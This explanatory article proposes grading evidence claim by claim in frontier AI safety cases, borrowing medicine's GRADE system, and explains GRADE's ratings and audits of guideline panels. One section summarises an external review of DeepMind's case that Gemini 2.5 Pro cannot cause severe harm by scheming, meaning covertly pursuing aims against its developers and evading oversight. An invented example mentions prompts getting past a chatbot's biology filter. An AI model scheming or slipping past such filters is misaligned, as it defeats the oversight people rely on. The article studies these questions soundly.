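# Grading evidence claim by claim within AI safety cases

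## Safety cases and the question of rating each claim

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system use evidence to argue, step by step, that it is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Since 2024, researchers and companies have begun to write them for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models. The reader is usually someone who must approve or reject the system, such as a regulator licensing a reactor or an executive deciding whether a model goes on sale.

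Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a developer making a safety case has to explain why its test results, taken together, show that the risk is acceptable, rather than only report good results. In their account, the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the explanation is convincing. A safety case also holds only within its stated scope. For example, an argument about a model that people use through a company's website does not carry over to the same model once anyone can download it.

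### From reactors to language models

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Until then, regulators had checked compliance with set rules. Under the new approach, they set a goal and the operator had to show how the plant met it. The reasoning was that the people who build and run a system know best how to make it safe, and that fixed rules lag behind changing technology. Other British industries followed: the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988, offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Aerospace and defence also adopted safety cases, and one of the most cited definitions of the term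 comes from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56.

After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, the official review described how a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt safety cases because the method looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. Buhl and colleagues likewise found little empirical evidence either way, though most practitioners consider the method effective.

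Safety cases came to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, in 2024, when Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues separately proposed them. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, took their definitions from those two papers, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In August 2024 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced a research programme on safety cases. It noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already written the idea into their policies, Anthropic as "affirmative cases" and Google DeepMind as a "safety case with red team validation", in which a group tries to break the safeguards.

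In its early guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Bu Shuqing (2026) reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that another team member must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the case, and that each senior reviewer can veto the run.

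Some safety engineers think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Feakins and colleagues object that developers tend to write the case after they have built the model, and then argue that the model is safe because testing found nothing bad. Aerospace engineers test how a bird strike affects an engine, but the engine is safe to fly because of decisions they made throughout its design.

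### Claims, arguments and evidence

Most safety cases are shaped like a tree. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) describe its three main parts in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. A claim is a statement about the world, for instance about the AI system, its users or its surroundings. Evidence is data that bears on a claim. An argument is the inference from evidence to a claim, or from several narrow claims to a broader one. The broadest claim, at the top of the tree, is the one the decision-maker cares about.

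In an invented example, a company wants to sell access to a chatbot that knows enough biology to be dangerous. The company's top claim is that selling access through its website poses no unacceptable risk of helping a novice make a biological weapon. It supports this with three subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Argument from evidence to subclaim |
|---|---|---|
| A. The chatbot's filter stops nearly every request for the dangerous steps | Outside testers sent 20,000 prompts over six weeks; 11 got through | The testers tried harder than a novice would |
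| B. Staff close an account that gets past the filter before its owner has learned enough to matter | One rehearsal, on a weekday, with staff who knew it was coming | Staff will react as they did in the rehearsal |
| C. Nobody outside the company can copy the model and run it without the filter | A security firm's audit of the servers, eight months old | The servers have not changed in ways that matter |

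The tree also needs a sideclaim that A, B and C cover every route by which a novice could get the help. Without it, all three could be true and the top claim still false, for instance if an employee with access to an unfiltered version passed its answers to a friend. A reviewer who raises this possibility has found a defeater, a specific reason why a claim or a step of the argument might fail.

### What a single verdict leaves out

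The top claim in this example is either true or false, as are most top claims in published work. Barrett and colleagues note that someone who reads the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" will still want to know how much confidence it deserves. An executive who reads only the chatbot's top claim cannot tell that one part of it rests on 20,000 prompts and another on a single rehearsal.

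One grade for the whole case would help only a little. A reviewer impressed by the filter tests might call the case "well supported" overall, which would hide the weak support for subclaim B. Yet 11 prompts did get through, and if staff would not catch the people behind such prompts, the company has no good ground for its top claim. Grading B separately would also point to an easy remedy, running the drill again at night without warning anyone.

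Outsiders have even less information. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write code for its products. The company could build its own safety argument around the model developer's safety case, but developers do not currently make safety cases available to customers for this purpose. If they did, an overall verdict alone would be of limited use to the robotics company, which has to know which subclaims still hold in a factory where people work beside the machines.

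One published safety case shows how much a single verdict can hide. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that conflict with its developers' intentions. DeepMind argued first that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances, and second that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They rated the evidence for separate claims on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

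The reviewers found moderate support in the tests for the claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real deployment, which the argument needs. They found the same gap for situational awareness. DeepMind had cited "threat modelling and examples" for the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only an analogy with the way companies supervise employees. As a counterexample, they offered the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment.

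This is good evidence that working claim by claim can expose weaknesses hidden in a top-level verdict, but weaker evidence that the grades themselves are useful. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued doing so because it forced them to look at it from several angles, but the team judged the resulting grades "not directly useful".

### The question GRADE raises

Medicine has long addressed a similar problem with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), its standard system for rating evidence and the advice that experts base on it. Its developers began work in 2000, and according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use it. A panel that follows GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low for each outcome that matters to the decision, such as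 stroke or serious bleeding, rather than giving a drug one mark for all its evidence. The panel then states separately how strongly it recommends the treatment.

A safety case could do the same for each subclaim. In the chatbot example, A, B and C would each carry a certainty rating and the reason for it. Buhl and colleagues, in their sketch of what a frontier AI safety case should contain, already ask developers to explain how confident they are in each claim. GRADE would add a shared scale and a fixed list of reasons for lowering a rating, so that a reader could compare a "low" in one company's case with a "low" in another's.

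Anyone who brings GRADE's ratings into safety cases also needs a rule for combining them, because subclaims depend on one another. A patient can weigh a treatment's well-proven benefit against a poorly understood side effect, but excellent evidence about the filter does not compensate for an unlocked server.

### Risk, certainty and decision

A rating of "low" next to a safety claim means only that the evidence for the claim is thin, but readers can easily mistake it for a warning that the system is dangerous. How likely harm is, how certain that estimate is, and what to do about it are separate questions, but the phrase "no unacceptable risk" combines them. It contains both an estimate of risk and a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, and readers will tend to assume that the evidence is good enough for both.

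Barrett and colleagues use a weather forecast to distinguish the first two. If a forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow, and past forecasts of sun were wrong one time in twenty, she can add that she is 95% confident. That figure describes the record of the forecasting, and it would make sense even if the forecast itself were a probability. A range can carry some of the same information. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends that an evaluator who is unsure of a 40% chance of inaccurate output give it as 25% to 50%. The range shows how unsure the evaluator is but not why, which a GRADE-style rating is meant to explain.

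*AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for assessing AI agents, gives every capability two separate marks. The first, from 0 to 3, is for how well the agent achieves the capability, and the second is for the evidence behind that judgment. A strong safeguard described only in the developer's documentation gets the top mark of 3 for strength and a mark near the bottom for evidence.

The release decision depends on the estimated risk, how certain that estimate is, and other factors. Suppose that two companies each put the yearly chance of a serious incident at 1 in 1,000, one from several years of operating a nearly identical system and the other from an afternoon's discussion among five employees. The estimates are the same, but the first is more certain. An executive might reasonably release the first system and offer the second to a few vetted customers while collecting better evidence. She might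 also refuse to release either if an incident would be catastrophic and nobody could recall the system afterwards. High certainty in an estimate does not support release if the estimated risk is large.

Certainty also depends on what the developer claims. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can make a sweeping claim with less confidence, such as that a system poses no cyber risk at all, or a weaker claim with more confidence, such as one about the probability of losses above a stated sum. The GRADE Working Group's definition of certainty suits the weaker kind of claim, because it describes how certain we are that a true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a system is unacceptable if its chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more per year. A reviewer could rate how certain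 the evidence makes it that the risk is below that threshold, and leave others to decide whether the threshold is right.

### A proposed transfer

No published AI safety case appears to apply GRADE, so rating subclaims in this way remains a proposal. DeepMind's outside reviewers took a similar approach using their own scale. The nearest use of GRADE itself in AI research is *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a literature review of methods for routing each input to the model or component it needs. The review adapted five of GRADE's criteria and rated every performance comparison between families of methods as low or very low certainty. It had started those comparisons at low because the studies were observational and chose their own baselines, which left little room for any other result. The same could happen in safety cases, and if nearly every subclaim is rated low, the ratings no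 longer help a decision-maker see where to look.

The GRADE Working Group also discourages "modified GRADE approaches" and lists minimum requirements for anyone who claims to use the system. These include evidence tables based on systematic reviews, which gather all the relevant studies on a question. A developer with one new model and a few weeks of in-house tests has no such studies to review. It could still rate each claim and give reasons, as GRADE does, if it published its own definitions of the four levels and did not call the result GRADE.

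## How GRADE rates each outcome: two medical decisions

A panel using GRADE first frames a question, then lists the outcomes that matter, rates the evidence for each one, and finally gives the evidence an overall rating. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) describes all of these steps, but the GRADE Book, online since 2024, is gradually replacing it. In 2025 the *BMJ* published a simplified version of GRADE, called Core GRADE, in seven papers.

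### The question and its outcomes

*Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) starts from a question with four parts: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. For example, should patients on ventilators in intensive care (the population) receive selective digestive decontamination (the intervention) rather than usual care (the comparison)? Decontamination is a course of antibiotics, applied in the mouth and gut and sometimes also injected, to kill bacteria before they cause pneumonia. The outcomes include death, pneumonia and the emergence of antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

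The panel can then score each outcome's importance to the decision from 1 to 9. Outcomes that score 7 to 9 are critical, and those that score 4 to 6 are important but not critical. The panel usually leaves out those that score 1 to 3. Panel members set these scores before they see the evidence, and base them on what matters to patients, whether or not researchers have measured it. A critical outcome that no study measured stays in the evidence table as an empty row, so readers can see where research is missing. The panel can revise its scores later, for instance if the studies reveal an unexpected serious side effect.

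### What a rating is about

In the Handbook, a reviewer's rating describes how close the true effect probably is to the estimate. Since 2017 the GRADE Working Group has defined certainty more exactly, as how sure reviewers are that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. The group's Guidance 41, *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, 2025), keeps this definition but drops a scheme that had confused users by sorting thresholds into levels of "contextualization". Raters now state which threshold or range they chose.

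*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses two thresholds, no effect and the minimal important difference (the smallest change that patients would consider important). In its example, the combined estimate from trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia is 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (the range in which the true effect plausibly lies) from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Reviewers rating the claim that steroids prevent some deaths have no reason to lower the rating for imprecision, because the whole interval shows a benefit. If they rate the claim that steroids prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, they lower the rating by one level, because the true figure could be as small as 6. With a threshold of 5 deaths, they would not lower it. The trials are the same in all three cases, so readers need to know the exact claim to interpret its rating.

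When the estimate falls short of the minimal important difference, reviewers rate their certainty that the treatment has little or no effect. A panel can therefore be highly certain that a drug has no worthwhile benefit. Core GRADE has standard wording for each level of certainty. At high certainty a treatment "improves" an outcome, at moderate it "likely improves" it, and at low it "may improve" it. At very low certainty, reviewers write that they are very uncertain.

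### The starting level

GRADE starts randomised trials at high certainty and other studies of treatments at low, including those that compare people who happened to take a drug with people who did not. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the lower start to confounding that statistical adjustment cannot remove. Doctors and patients choose who takes a drug, so those who take it may have been healthier or sicker from the start in ways nobody recorded. In a large trial, random assignment evens out such differences. Expert opinion has no level of its own, and a panel that relies on an expert has to describe the evidence behind the opinion.

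A study with no comparison group nearly always ends up rated very low, except when it measures harms that only treated people can suffer. One study followed more than 97,000 people after an outpatient colonoscopy and counted hospital admissions within 30 days for intestinal bleeding (1.64 per 1,000) and perforation (0.85 per 1,000). Because these events rarely happen on their own in any given month, Guyatt and colleagues consider such a study as good as a rigorous trial for this purpose.

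### Reasons to lower or raise a rating

From its starting level, a rating can fall for five reasons and rise for three. The examples here are from the Handbook.

| Reason | Definition | Largest change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in a study's design or conduct that could distort its result | Down two levels | Surgeons who knew which patients had had back surgery judged the results on an untested scale |
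| Inconsistency | Large differences between studies that nobody can explain | Down two levels | Two trials suggest benefit and two suggest harm |
| Indirectness | A mismatch between what the studies tested and what the decision needs to know | Down two levels | A panel on bird flu has only trials of antivirals for seasonal flu |
| Imprecision | Too few patients or events to pin down the effect | Down two levels | The only trial of probiotics for inducing remission in Crohn's disease had 11 patients |
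| Publication bias | Studies with unwelcome results stay unpublished | Down one level | Journals published 37 of 38 antidepressant trials that US regulators viewed as positive, but only 14 of 36 negative ones |
| Large effect | An effect too big for hidden differences between patients to explain easily | Up two levels | Babies who slept on their fronts had about four times the odds of sudden infant death |
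| Dose-response | More of the treatment goes with more of the effect | Up one level | Among sepsis patients with low blood pressure, deaths rose with each hour's delay in giving antibiotics |
| Opposing confounding | Any remaining confounding would have hidden the effect | Up one level | Condom users had less HIV even though they probably had more partners |

A summary table in the Handbook allows reviewers to lower a rating by up to two levels for publication bias, but the text sets a maximum of one because reviewers can rarely tell how many studies are missing.

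**Risk of bias.** Reviewers first mark each study as having a high or low risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues advise lowering the rating if the high-risk studies dominate the combined result, and suggest a cut-off of 55% or 65% of its statistical weight. If the low-risk studies provide enough evidence, reviewers compare the two groups. In one review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, treatment was associated with hospital stays one day shorter in the low-risk trials and 4.4 days shorter in the high-risk trials. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower the rating. If the two groups had agreed, they would have used all the trials and still not lowered it.

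The likely direction of a bias also matters. In trials of the malaria drug primaquine, doctors knew which patients were taking the extra drug and would have been quick to blame it for any symptoms. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so this flaw was a reason to trust the result more.

**Inconsistency.** When trial results differ, reviewers look for an explanation before they lower a rating. Trials of an operation to clear a narrowed neck artery gave conflicting results. Reviewers explained the conflict by separating patients with symptoms and severe narrowing, who benefited, from patients with moderate narrowing and no symptoms, who did not. They then rated the evidence for each group separately and did not lower either rating.

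Apparent agreement between trials can also be misleading. Trials of the painkiller rofecoxib showed no statistical sign of disagreement about heart attacks. But in trials where an outside committee judged which events were heart attacks, patients on the drug had almost four times the risk, while the other trials showed no clear increase.

The gap between DeepMind's stealth tests and real deployment is an example of **indirectness**. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 5* how indirectness differs from inconsistency. A panel with trials in both older and younger patients can test whether the effect differs between them. If the panel cares about older patients but has trials only in younger ones, it has to reason from biology or from similar conditions, which is less secure.

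Good evidence can become indirect over time. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths from covid-19. After the omicron variant became dominant, laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised it much less well. Nobody had found a fault in the trials, but a guideline panel then judged them to be very indirect evidence about current patients and advised against the treatments.

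Indirect evidence can still be the best available. One review team wanted to know whether mechanical heart valves, which require long-term blood thinners, cause more bleeding in dialysis patients than valves made from animal tissue. Studies of dialysis patients provided only very low-certainty evidence. Five randomised trials in other patients found about three times as much bleeding with the blood thinner warfarin as with placebo. The team lowered the certainty of the trial evidence by one level because the patients were different, which left it at moderate.

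How much to lower a rating also depends on how far the measurement is from what patients care about. Schünemann and colleagues would take off one level if a study measured bone density instead of fractures, and two if it measured calcium and phosphate levels instead of heart attacks.

**Imprecision.** Reviewers lower a rating by one level when the confidence interval crosses their chosen threshold, and usually by two when it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. Trials of a reduced steroid dose for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, gave a best estimate of 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 60 fewer to 36 more. If the minimal important difference is 10 per 1,000, that interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, so the rating drops two levels, from high to low. Guyatt and colleagues suggest checking the rating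 against the standard wording. Most readers would accept that the lower dose "may" reduce deaths, but not that it "likely" does.

A narrow confidence interval around a very large effect can be misleading. In the Handbook's example, investigators stopped a trial of a heart drug in surgical patients early, when 2 of 59 treated patients and 18 of 53 untreated patients had died or had a heart attack. The interval put the smallest plausible benefit at a 59% cut in risk. But if five of the events in the untreated group had occurred in the treated group instead, the result would no longer have been statistically significant. So when an effect is this large, reviewers also check whether the studies together have at least as many patients as a single well-planned trial would need.

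**Publication bias.** Unpublished results can considerably change the estimated effect of a treatment when they come to light. Published trials of the antidepressant reboxetine, for example, overstated its benefit over placebo by up to 115%. More often, reviewers have to guess whether results are missing. Guyatt and colleagues advise them to consider lowering the rating when all the studies are small and companies with a stake in the result funded most of them.

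**Raising a rating.** Reviewers raise ratings mainly for non-randomised studies that they have not already marked down. They can raise a rating by one level if risk doubles or halves, and by two if it changes fivefold, because hidden differences between patients are unlikely to explain a twofold change and very unlikely to explain a fivefold one. A dose-response pattern can also raise a rating, but it can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer in people who drank more coffee, but the cause was smoking, and people who smoked more also drank more coffee. *Core GRADE 4* keeps large effects and dose-response as reasons to raise a rating and leaves out opposing confounding.

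### Why stroke and death can get different ratings

Suppose a randomised trial compares two drugs, and the doctors know which patient is taking which. The trial counts strokes and deaths from any cause. Someone has to decide whether an hour of numbness was a stroke, and a doctor who believes in the new drug may be less likely to call it one. Deaths require no such judgement. Schünemann and colleagues say that reviewers might reasonably lower the rating for stroke and leave the rating for death at "high". Missing data can also lead to different ratings for different outcomes, because researchers can often find out whether a former participant is alive even when they cannot find out that person's quality of life.

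Lack of blinding can also bias results on deaths, because doctors who know who is on which drug may treat the two groups differently in other ways. Guyatt and colleagues consider this a serious worry in a heart failure trial, where doctors have many other powerful treatments, but not in a multiple sclerosis trial, where no other treatment has been shown to affect survival.

GRADE therefore does not give a study a single mark. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of the handbook that Cochrane's reviewers use, shows the resulting ratings for compression stockings on long flights.

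| Outcome | Result with stockings | Certainty | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot without symptoms | 1 per 1,000 low-risk travellers, instead of 10 | High | No reason to lower it |
| Clot in a surface vein | 6 per 1,000, instead of 13 | Moderate | The interval includes a small increase |
| Swelling after the flight | 4.7 points lower on a 10-point scale | Low | Nobody had validated the scale, and the assessors knew who wore stockings |

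None of the 2,821 travellers developed a clot in the lungs. The table gives no rating for that outcome, but according to a footnote, reviewers could rate the certainty as high if the studies had looked for such clots properly. Even then, a claim that these clots are rare would need to specify a threshold. By a common rule of thumb, no events in 2,821 people is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 940. The studies could therefore support a claim that fewer than 1 traveller in 100 gets such a clot, but not that fewer than 1 in 100,000 does.

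### Judgement instead of a score

Schünemann and colleagues warn reviewers against simply starting at four points, subtracting one for each problem and reading off the level. The deductions do add up, but each problem is a matter of degree, and reviewers have to consider them together. Suppose a reviewer has slight concerns about bias, inconsistency and imprecision, none serious enough to lower the rating alone. One reviewer might excuse all three and rate the evidence high, while another might take off one level for the three combined. Both would be following GRADE, provided they explained in a footnote which concern they had acted on and why they had not counted the others.

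Reviewers have similar freedom earlier, when they decide which studies have a high risk of bias. In three reviews that Guyatt and colleagues describe, one team called a study high-risk if it had one serious flaw, another required two, and the third required three. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and doubt any higher one. They also concede that nobody knows how often a risk of bias produces actual bias, and that nobody is likely to find out.

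According to Schünemann and colleagues, GRADE's great merit is "not that it ensures reproducible judgments but that it requires explicit judgment". They cite evidence that trained raters reach reliable ratings, but expect some legitimate disagreement to remain. A reader who disagrees with the "low" rating for swelling can see from the footnote that it depends on the scale and the assessors, and can argue about those.

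### The lowest critical outcome

Systematic reviewers stop once they have rated each outcome. A guideline panel also gives one overall rating to the evidence behind its recommendation, normally the lowest rating among the critical outcomes. CDC's *Overall Certainty of Evidence*, a handbook chapter for the US vaccine advisory committee, gives an example in which certainty is high for deaths, moderate for hospital stays and serious side effects, and low for quality of life. The first three outcomes are critical, while quality of life is important but not critical, so the overall rating is moderate.

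The reasoning is that a panel cannot be more certain about a decision than it is about each thing the decision depends on. If the panel averaged the ratings instead, more evidence about the benefits could make up for uncertainty about a serious harm. But the rule makes the overall rating depend heavily on which outcomes the panel calls critical.

### Decontamination: the same evidence, high or low

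The Handbook's example of this is selective digestive decontamination. High-quality randomised trials suggested that the regimen reduced infections and probably deaths. It was far less clear whether the regimen encouraged resistant bacteria and how much that would matter to patients, and Schünemann and colleagues thought low was a reasonable rating for that evidence. A panel that considers resistance critical, and might score it 7 on the nine-point scale, must therefore rate the evidence low overall, while a panel that considers it important but not critical, and might score it 6, rates the evidence high overall.

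Two panels could agree about every study and still publish overall ratings two levels apart if they disagreed about how much resistance matters to the decision. A reader who saw only the overall ratings might think one panel had misread the trials. The ratings for each outcome would show that both panels rated the evidence on resistance as low and that only one let it decide the overall rating.

Clinicians have had reason to consider resistance a critical outcome. Those surveyed internationally in *Clinical stakeholders' opinions on the use of selective decontamination* tended to agree that research had not adequately addressed it, with a median score of 7 out of 9. Later guidance has responded by limiting where the advice applies. The 2022 update of *Strategies to prevent ventilator-associated pneumonia, ventilator-associated events, and nonventilator hospital-acquired pneumonia*, written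 for US hospitals, rates the evidence as high. It lets intensive care units consider decontamination where resistant bacteria are rare and advises against it where they are common. The 2026 Surviving Sepsis guidelines rate the evidence as moderate and suggest the regimen for ventilated adults with sepsis, again only in units with little resistance.

Hurley (2026), in *Surviving sepsis guideline suggesting Selective digestive decontamination is unsafe*, thinks even that is too generous. The trials together show about 8% fewer deaths, but the 27 that randomized individual patients show 15% fewer, while the three that randomized whole intensive care units show no difference. Hurley also objects that none of the trials was limited to patients with sepsis. In GRADE's terms, the first objection is about inconsistency and the second is about indirectness. The evidence of inconsistency is suggestive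 but not decisive, because the result from the three unit-wide trials is too imprecise to rule out an 8% reduction.

Hurley's main objection is that the guideline overlooked an outcome. Patients receiving decontamination may make untreated patients in the same unit sicker, for example by passing on bacteria. That would be a harm in itself, and it would also make the treatment look better than it is when a trial compares the two groups side by side. Hurley does not show that this happens, and he admits that a trial to settle the question would be difficult and ethically fraught. But if he is right, rating the listed outcomes more carefully would not have revealed the problem. The chatbot's safety case needed a sideclaim for the same reason.

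### Statins: when a critical outcome stops mattering

Schünemann and colleagues also describe a decision in which the lowest rating should not count. The question is whether people at high risk of cardiovascular disease, but with no documented coronary heart disease, should take statins. A panel would probably begin with four critical outcomes: cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes and side effects. The evidence showed with high certainty that statins reduced heart attacks and strokes, and that serious side effects were unusual and went away when people stopped the drug. Trials also found fewer coronary deaths, but the reduction was not statistically significant, so the certainty for that outcome was only moderate.

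The overall rating is high, although the usual rule would make it moderate. The panel doesn't need the evidence on coronary deaths to make its decision, because most people would take a statin to avoid a heart attack or a stroke, whether or not it also made a coronary death less likely. The recommendation stays the same across the plausible range of effects on coronary deaths, as long as an increase is very unlikely. The evidence table still shows the moderate rating for coronary deaths.

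The same can happen with screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in the body's main artery. A panel may first rate deaths from all causes as a critical outcome, then find clear evidence that screening prevents deaths from aneurysms but no firm evidence that it reduces deaths overall. Chance variation in other causes of death could easily hide the benefit. If the fall in aneurysm deaths is convincing enough to justify screening, overall mortality is no longer critical to the decision.

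The other exception is for an outcome that turns out to be irrelevant. A panel may initially call a side effect critical and then learn that it occurs very rarely. The panel can then reclassify the side effect as important but not critical, so the rating for that outcome no longer limits the overall rating.

A panel could abuse either exception, because it reclassifies outcomes after seeing the results and might be tempted to drop the one with the weakest evidence. Schünemann and colleagues say such changes need careful thought and are probably rare. The statin case also suggests testing whether any plausible result for the outcome would change the decision. No plausible result for coronary deaths would have changed it, provided that statins were very unlikely to increase them. For decontamination, the plausible results range from no effect on resistance to a spread of infections that doctors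 struggle to treat, and a panel that feared the second would not recommend the regimen. CDC also caps the overall rating at the rating for the critical harm, even when a panel changes which outcomes are critical.

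## How guideline panels have misapplied GRADE

After rating its evidence, a panel must decide what to recommend and how firmly. Many panels have given firm advice based on evidence they rated as low, which GRADE permits only in a few situations. Some have relabelled their advice to avoid having the evidence rated, and some reviewers have made mistakes in the ratings. Most evidence of these errors comes from audits in which researchers compared hundreds of published recommendations with GRADE's rules.

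### Certainty and strength

GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Schünemann and colleagues define strength as a panel's confidence that a treatment's desirable effects outweigh its undesirable ones, or the reverse, across the patients the recommendation covers. Doctors should give a strongly recommended treatment to most of these patients, and health authorities can check whether they do. When the recommendation is conditional, doctors should expect patients' choices to vary and should spend time helping each of them decide.

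Suppose the best estimate is that a drug prevents 20 strokes per 1,000 patients and causes 5 serious bleeds. If the evidence is good, nearly everyone would take the drug, and a strong recommendation saves doctors a long conversation. If the evidence is so weak that the drug might prevent no strokes, some patients would rather not risk a bleed, but a strong recommendation would lead their doctors to skip the conversation where these patients could say so.

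Low certainty usually rules out a strong recommendation. Lima, Mirza and Guyatt (2023) point out in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* that a panel unsure of a treatment's benefits and harms can hardly be sure that one outweighs the other. They advise clinicians to treat a strong recommendation for a treatment based on low-certainty evidence as a red flag. In *Core GRADE 7*, which covers the simplified version of GRADE, Guyatt (2025) likewise reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, except in special circumstances.

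High certainty does not guarantee a strong recommendation. Compared with the older drug cyclosporine, tacrolimus keeps more transplanted kidneys working but causes diabetes in more patients. A panel could be certain of both effects and still make a conditional recommendation, because patients may reasonably disagree about which matters more.

### When GRADE allows firm advice on weak evidence

Schünemann and colleagues list five situations in which a panel may make a strong recommendation on low or very low certainty evidence. In each, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved the recommendation wrong.

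| Situation | Strong recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The patient may die, and weak evidence suggests that a treatment helps | For the treatment | Plasma or vitamin K for a patient on warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull |
| The benefit is uncertain, but good evidence shows harm or a very high cost | Against the treatment | Head-to-toe scans to screen for cancer |
| Two treatments may work equally well, and one is clearly less harmful or costly | For the safer or cheaper one | Antibiotics, instead of radiation or stomach surgery, for an early stomach lymphoma linked to a bacterium |
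| Two treatments clearly work equally well, and one may be more harmful | Against the one that may be more harmful | ACE inhibitors for high blood pressure in pregnancy |
| Weak evidence suggests that a treatment could cause catastrophic harm | Against the treatment | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer or at risk of it |

Blastomycosis, a fungal infection that can kill once it spreads through the body, is an example of the life-threatening case. Doctors can treat it with amphotericin B or itraconazole. Good evidence shows that amphotericin is more toxic, and weak evidence suggests it saves more lives. The guideline panel strongly recommended amphotericin. If the panel was wrong, patients suffered unnecessary side effects, but if it had wrongly chosen itraconazole, some of them would have died.

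MAGICapp, a guideline-writing software, has a help page titled *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*. In a table on that page, Guyatt says a threat to life justifies such a recommendation only if the side effects are tolerable and the extra cost is small for the possible benefit. His example is bird flu, for which the only evidence on antivirals came from seasonal flu. The World Health Organization (WHO) still strongly recommended the antiviral oseltamivir, because bird flu killed many of those infected and there was no effective alternative.

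Most of the exceptions support caution. Only the first lets a panel strongly recommend a treatment of uncertain benefit to patients who would otherwise go without it.

### How often panels break the rule

Auditors call a strong recommendation "discordant" when it rests on evidence of low or very low certainty. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) reviewed the 116 guidelines that WHO issued between adopting GRADE in 2007 and the end of 2012. Panels had graded both certainty and strength in 43 of them, which contained 456 recommendations. Of these, 289 were strong, and 160 of the strong ones were discordant.

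Alexander, Brito and colleagues, in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence* (2016), then had teams of reviewers classify all 160 recommendations independently. Only 25 fitted one of the five exceptions. In 33 cases, the panel should have rated the evidence moderate or high. Another 29 were good practice statements, advice so obviously right that rating the evidence is pointless. The remaining 73 should have been conditional recommendations.

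In his doctoral thesis, Alexander (2015) argues that these 73 recommendations are the most worrying. In the underrated cases and the good practice statements, the firm advice was right and only the certainty rating was wrong. In the 73, WHO told doctors and health ministries to go ahead when they should have stopped to think. These made up 16% of all WHO's graded recommendations in those years. An earlier audit of the Endocrine Society, a US-based body of hormone specialists, had similar results. Of the 121 discordant recommendations it found, 35 fitted an exception and 33 should have been conditional.

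*Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) audited two sets of American guidelines. Twelve, from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, covered heart disease and contained 1,434 recommendations. The other 69, from the American Society of Clinical Oncology, covered cancer and contained 1,094. The audit judged the guidelines against a GRADE rule that these organisations had not formally adopted. They use their own grading scales, but both scales separate the quality of the evidence from the strength of the advice, as GRADE does.

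The team found 232 discordant recommendations on heart disease and 122 on cancer. Two reviewers independently checked each one against the five exceptions. They classified 206 of the heart disease recommendations and 82 of the cancer recommendations as inappropriate because these fitted none of the exceptions. The reviewers agreed well, with kappa scores of 0.74 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

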